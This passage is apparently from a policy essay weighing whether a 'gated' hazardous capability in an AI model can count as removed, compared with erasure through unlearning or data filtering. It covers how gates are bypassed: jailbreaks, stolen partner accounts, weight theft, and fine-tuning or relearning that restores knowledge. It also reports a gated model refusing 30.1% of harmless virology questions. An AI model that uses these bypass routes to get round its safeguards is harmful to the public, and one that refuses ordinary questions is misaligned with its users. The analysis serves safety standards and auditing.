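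Each additional partner gives outsiders another possible way to get access. If each partner had an independent 0.2% chance per year of letting an outsider through, the chance of at least one failure in a given year would be about 8% with 40 partners and 33% with the 200 or so that Anthropic had by June.

But one success does not always give an attacker the whole capability. A narrow jailbreak may yield a single answer, and a stolen account works only until someone closes it, but nobody can take back stolen weights. Erasure can also fail permanently, when someone downloads an open-weight model, restores the capability and posts the result. The objection is strongest where a failure is permanent, and much weaker for a service that the developer can switch off.

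### What people understand by "removed"

1. Buyers and officials take "removed" to mean that nobody can get the capability from the model.
2. Somebody can get it from a gated model.
3. Buyers and officials who believe otherwise may guard the model too loosely, or allow its release in a form that lets people open the gate.
4. Developers should therefore not describe a gated capability as removed.

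Yoon, Jun and No take this view of research papers, and Hutson, Whitney and Conrad take a similar view of the legal duty to delete personal data.

The claim about what buyers understand is a guess, though a survey could test it. A standard could also define "removed" to include gates. Specialists would know what the word meant, but a hospital manager who reads it in a sales brochure is unlikely to look up the definition. She may install the weights on an ordinary server because she thinks they contain nothing worth stealing.

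This argument is a reason to avoid a misleading word, but it doesn't settle whether gates are safe enough to use. In the Fable 5 case, US officials approved the product even though they knew the capability was still there.

### Less reason to develop erasure

1. Gating a capability usually costs less than erasing it.
2. If a standard counts both as removal, most developers will choose the gate.
3. Researchers will then have less money and less reason to improve erasure.
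4. A standard should therefore reward erasure alone.

The cost difference depends on whether the developer has already trained the model. Filtering adds little to the computing needed for a new model, so it may be cheaper than maintaining a gate for years. But a developer with a finished model would have to pay to train another.

It is less clear that accepting a gate would hurt research. In 2023, Casper considered deep removal neglected, and a reader who replied to him doubted that academics would fix this by default, because they mostly studied how to remove individual records. Researchers have since developed better filters and removable modules, though no standard required them. Anthropic has also studied filtering, although it relies on gates for its own products.

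Requiring erasure could also encourage developers to game a relearning test by choosing a weak control model or training specifically against the inspector's attack. A better rule may be one like the French data-protection regulator's, which tolerates some filters for now but expects more as unlearning improves.

### Defenders need the capability

The best reason to keep a hazardous capability is that some people need it to protect others:

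1. Network defenders and medical researchers need some hazardous capabilities.
2. If developers erase these capabilities from every model, nobody can use them for protection.
3. A gate can admit approved users and keep others out.
4. A standard should therefore allow gates.

The need is easiest to show in cybersecurity, where companies with access to Mythos Preview were supposed to use it only to find and fix serious flaws. CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, describes the restrictions as a way to manage misuse while partners did this defensive work. In biology, Lee and colleagues note that the facts used to develop vaccines also make it easier to create biological threats.

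However, a developer can serve defenders without keeping the capability in its public model, by running a separate model for them or attaching a removable module. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of Casper's essay, would keep dangerous facts in a database for authorised users, as would O'Brien and colleagues. He thinks skills are harder to separate, because the same laboratory skills can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and he accepts logged and monitored access to those.

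Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview despite vetting. Erasing the capability from Anthropic's public models would not have stopped them, because they used the version for approved partners. If defenders are to have the capability, someone has to guard it well. That justifies a permit for the restricted version, but not reporting the capability as removed.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

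1. Hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.
2. Erasing the hazardous part damages the harmless part.
3. A gate causes less damage.
4. A standard should therefore accept gates.

Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning can produce new hazards. For example, a model that has unlearned one way to make a chemical might suggest another way that yields something harmful. Lee and colleagues object that filtering requires a new training run whenever the definition of a hazard changes.

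Their own results suggest that the gate has a modest advantage. When models answered ordinary virology questions in their own words, the untreated model got 34.3% right, the token-gated model 29.5% and the RMU model 24.7%. The gated model refused 30.1% of these harmless questions, while the RMU model refused none but gave wrong answers more often. A student may prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, but she gets no help with virology either way.

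Lee and colleagues did not compare their gate with filtering the training data, which did no measurable damage outside biology in *Deep Ignorance*. This argument for gates is therefore fairly good when the alternative is to modify a finished model, but weaker when the developer can filter before training. It is strongest for cybersecurity, where hardly anyone knows how to remove the hazard without making the model worse at programming.

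### A gate can be repaired

1. Every safeguard has faults that its makers miss.
2. A developer can quickly repair a gate and watch who uses it.
3. Correcting a failed erasure may require a new model.
4. Gates are therefore safer in the long run.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in under three weeks supports this argument, but the advantage depends on the developer controlling the model. A developer cannot repair a downloaded copy or see requests sent to a machine a customer has disconnected from the internet.

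Monitoring may also miss an outsider who uses a contractor's account, because the activity in the log can look like an approved user's. Bloomberg's report on Mythos Preview appeared two weeks after the first access, and Anthropic responded publicly that it was investigating "a report" of the access. That statement does not establish whether the company's own monitoring had already raised an alarm.

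A developer can use both methods, erasing what it can and then adding a classifier. If the erasure turns out to be incomplete, the classifier provides some protection while the developer trains a replacement model.

### Erasure is a matter of degree

This argument accepts the cost definition of erasure and tries to use it in favour of gates:

1. A capability counts as erased when restoring it takes enough effort.
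2. Effort varies by degrees, with no natural point at which a capability is gone.
3. A gate also makes the capability harder to obtain.
4. A standard should therefore set a level of effort and accept any method that reaches it, including a gate.

Barez and colleagues support the second step by observing that laws treat data as either deleted or not, while "technical reality operates on a continuous spectrum".

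The conclusion is right, but it does little to support accepting gates. A standard based on effort must specify whose effort counts. Whoever holds the token or controls the switch can open the gate with almost no effort. A thief may need to train the gated model only a hundredth as much as a filtered control. Both cases fall well short of a standard that requires a ratio near 1, and the lack of a natural boundary does not make a ratio of 0.01 equivalent to a ratio of 1.

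A gate could meet such a standard only against people who don't have access to the weights. A regulator could reasonably set a level of effort for those people too, but it would then be certifying the service rather than the model.

### Knowing what to refuse

1. A safe model should refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones that resemble them.
2. It does this more precisely when it knows the hazardous answers.
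3. Erasing the knowledge therefore makes refusals worse.
4. A standard should accept a gate that keeps the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues are the main advocates of this view, and their experiment with written answers supports it more strongly than the multiple-choice version did. The rank correlation between retained hazardous knowledge and selective refusal rose from 0.54 to 0.68. On 142 hazardous questions whose correct answers would help an attacker act, the RMU model gave actionable detail in 38.7% of its replies, compared with 8.5% for the gated model and 88.7% for the untreated one. Partial unlearning can evidently weaken a model's knowledge of a subject without making it reliably refuse to discuss it.

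A thoroughly erased model has less need for precise refusals, because it has little to reveal if it answers an attacker's question about a virus. Precision still matters when a user supplies hazardous papers in the prompt, since a model that does not recognise the danger may help interpret them. Another reader of Casper's essay compares a model taught only harmless things to a rabbit that cannot defend itself against predators.

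The argument matters less to a developer willing to have its model refuse a whole subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions even though they knew little medicine.

### Gates only where the developer keeps the weights

One compromise is to accept a gate as removal if the weights never leave the developer's control. This addresses several objections, because users cannot freely retrain the model and the developer can repair the gate or shut down the service. Lee and colleagues, who make the fullest published case for keeping hazardous knowledge, limit their design to such models.

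The compromise works only if the developer keeps the weights secure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes recommendations of security level 2 (SL2) for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, even though well-resourced states might want the cyber models. RAND's SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A rule that requires only that the developer keep the weights would therefore allow a gate on a model that a disgruntled employee could copy. The rule also has to name a security level and stop accepting the gate if the developer later publishes or sells the weights.

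Even with perfect security, this position allows a developer to call a capability removed and switch it back on the next morning.

### Gates whose key or module no longer exists

A stricter compromise is to accept a gate only after the developer has destroyed the means of opening it. RAND includes a similar rule in SL5, an "irrecoverable key policy" that allows no alternative way to retrieve a lost key. For a language model, the developer would have to destroy a well-isolated module, because losing a token does not remove the knowledge.

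This compromise in effect requires erasure but lets the developer delay it. For instance, the developer can serve vaccine researchers during an outbreak and destroy the module afterwards. But the developer gives up the main benefit of a gate as soon as it claims removal, and it has to convince an inspector that no copy survives.

Proving this is harder for a module than for a whole model, because a module is so much smaller. RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights, although the experts disagreed about how well this works. The time needed to copy a file out is

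time = size / permitted rate.

A developer that isolates a capability well also makes it easier to steal. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy, while a 700-megabyte module, about the size of those in the largest GRAM model, would take 12 minutes. An employee could memorise a short token. The developer therefore has to guard the module more closely than the rest of the model.

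### Gates as mitigation under another name

The remaining compromise lets developers use gates wherever the gates reduce the risk enough, but forbids them to describe the capability as removed. They could call it "gated" or "restricted". Defenders keep their access to the capability, developers can repair their safeguards, and buyers know that the weights still contain the capability and may be a target for theft.

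Critics could rightly object that a change of wording does not stop a thief, so this position needs a separate rule on how much risk is acceptable and how well the developer must protect the weights. The position may also give developers little reason to pursue erasure if both labels lead to the same permission. A regulator could address this by giving developers who earn the "removed" label advantages such as lighter security duties or permission to publish the weights.

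### Four ways to deploy the model

Whether to accept a developer's proposal to put a model's dangerous capability behind a gate depends on the position one takes and on who gets the weights.

| Position | Hosted model | Hosted model that users may fine-tune | Weights at a customer's site | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require erasure | Reject the gate | Reject | Reject | Reject |
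| Accept effective gates as removal | Accept | Accept if the gate survives fine-tuning | Accept if hardware seals the weights | Reject |
| Accept them only where the developer keeps the weights | Accept | Accept if the gate survives fine-tuning | Reject | Reject |
| Accept them only once the key or module is gone | Accept if the rest of the model passes a relearning test | The same | The same | The same |
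| Allow them as mitigation, never as removal | Allow as "gated" | Allow as "gated" if the gate survives fine-tuning | Allow as "gated" if hardware seals the weights | Reject |

All five positions rule out a working gate in an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can open the gate or bypass it with further training. All five could allow a public file from which the developer has deleted a well-isolated module, though a strict advocate of erasure may add that a developer who keeps the module still has the capability.

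The sharpest disagreement is over ordinary hosted models, where gates work best. Someone who requires erasure would reject Fable 5's gate however well it performed. Those who accept gates as mitigation would judge it by its performance and the security of the weights. Those who accept gates as removal would use the same criteria, and the two groups would disagree only about whether to call it removal.

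A gate inside the weights is unlikely to survive fine-tuning. A classifier outside the model is more robust, but each customer's training may change how the model phrases hazardous answers, and a classifier tested on the original model may miss them. The developer therefore has to screen the training examples and test the gate again on the fine-tuned model.

The least settled case is a model that runs at a customer's site, where the developer may legally own the weights but the customer has the machine. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware-enforced protection for the weights. A related technique, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The customer also has plenty of time to attack the hardware, and some of the attack methods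 RAND describes involve physical access. The first compromise would have to specify whether a developer still "keeps" the weights when they are on sealed hardware there.

The positions also ask for different things before and after release.

| Position | Weight security | Developer's copies | Audit | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require erasure | Protect any complete copy | Destroy them, or limit the claim to the released model | Compare relearning with a filtered control | When a better recovery method appears |
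| Accept effective gates as removal | Withstand the likely thieves | List and guard every copy | Attack the gate and examine security | After each change to the model or gate |
| Accept them only where the developer keeps the weights | Meet a named level for as long as the capability is dangerous | Keep all copies in-house | Attack the gate and examine security | The same, and after any breach |
| Accept them only once the key or module is gone | Protect the key or module until its destruction | Keep no means of restoring the capability | Check the destruction and run a relearning test | When a better recovery method appears |
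| Allow them as mitigation, never as removal | Match the danger of the ungated model | Declare and guard every copy | Attack the gate and check the developer's public wording | After each change, and after any breach |

Casper's list of tests would help with most of these audits. He would ask hazardous questions in less widely spoken languages, try jailbreaks, fine-tune the model on a little data, put relevant papers in the prompt and look for the knowledge inside the model. He also wants any method to work better than simply telling an ordinary model to pretend it knows nothing about the subject.

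A developer's options after a failed re-test depend on how the model is deployed. It can withdraw a hosted model the same day. To withdraw a model running at a customer's site, it needs a contract that lets it do so, or hardware that stops running the model when its permission expires. Once a model's weights are openly released, the developer can only warn people, so before release it has to allow a larger margin for better attacks.
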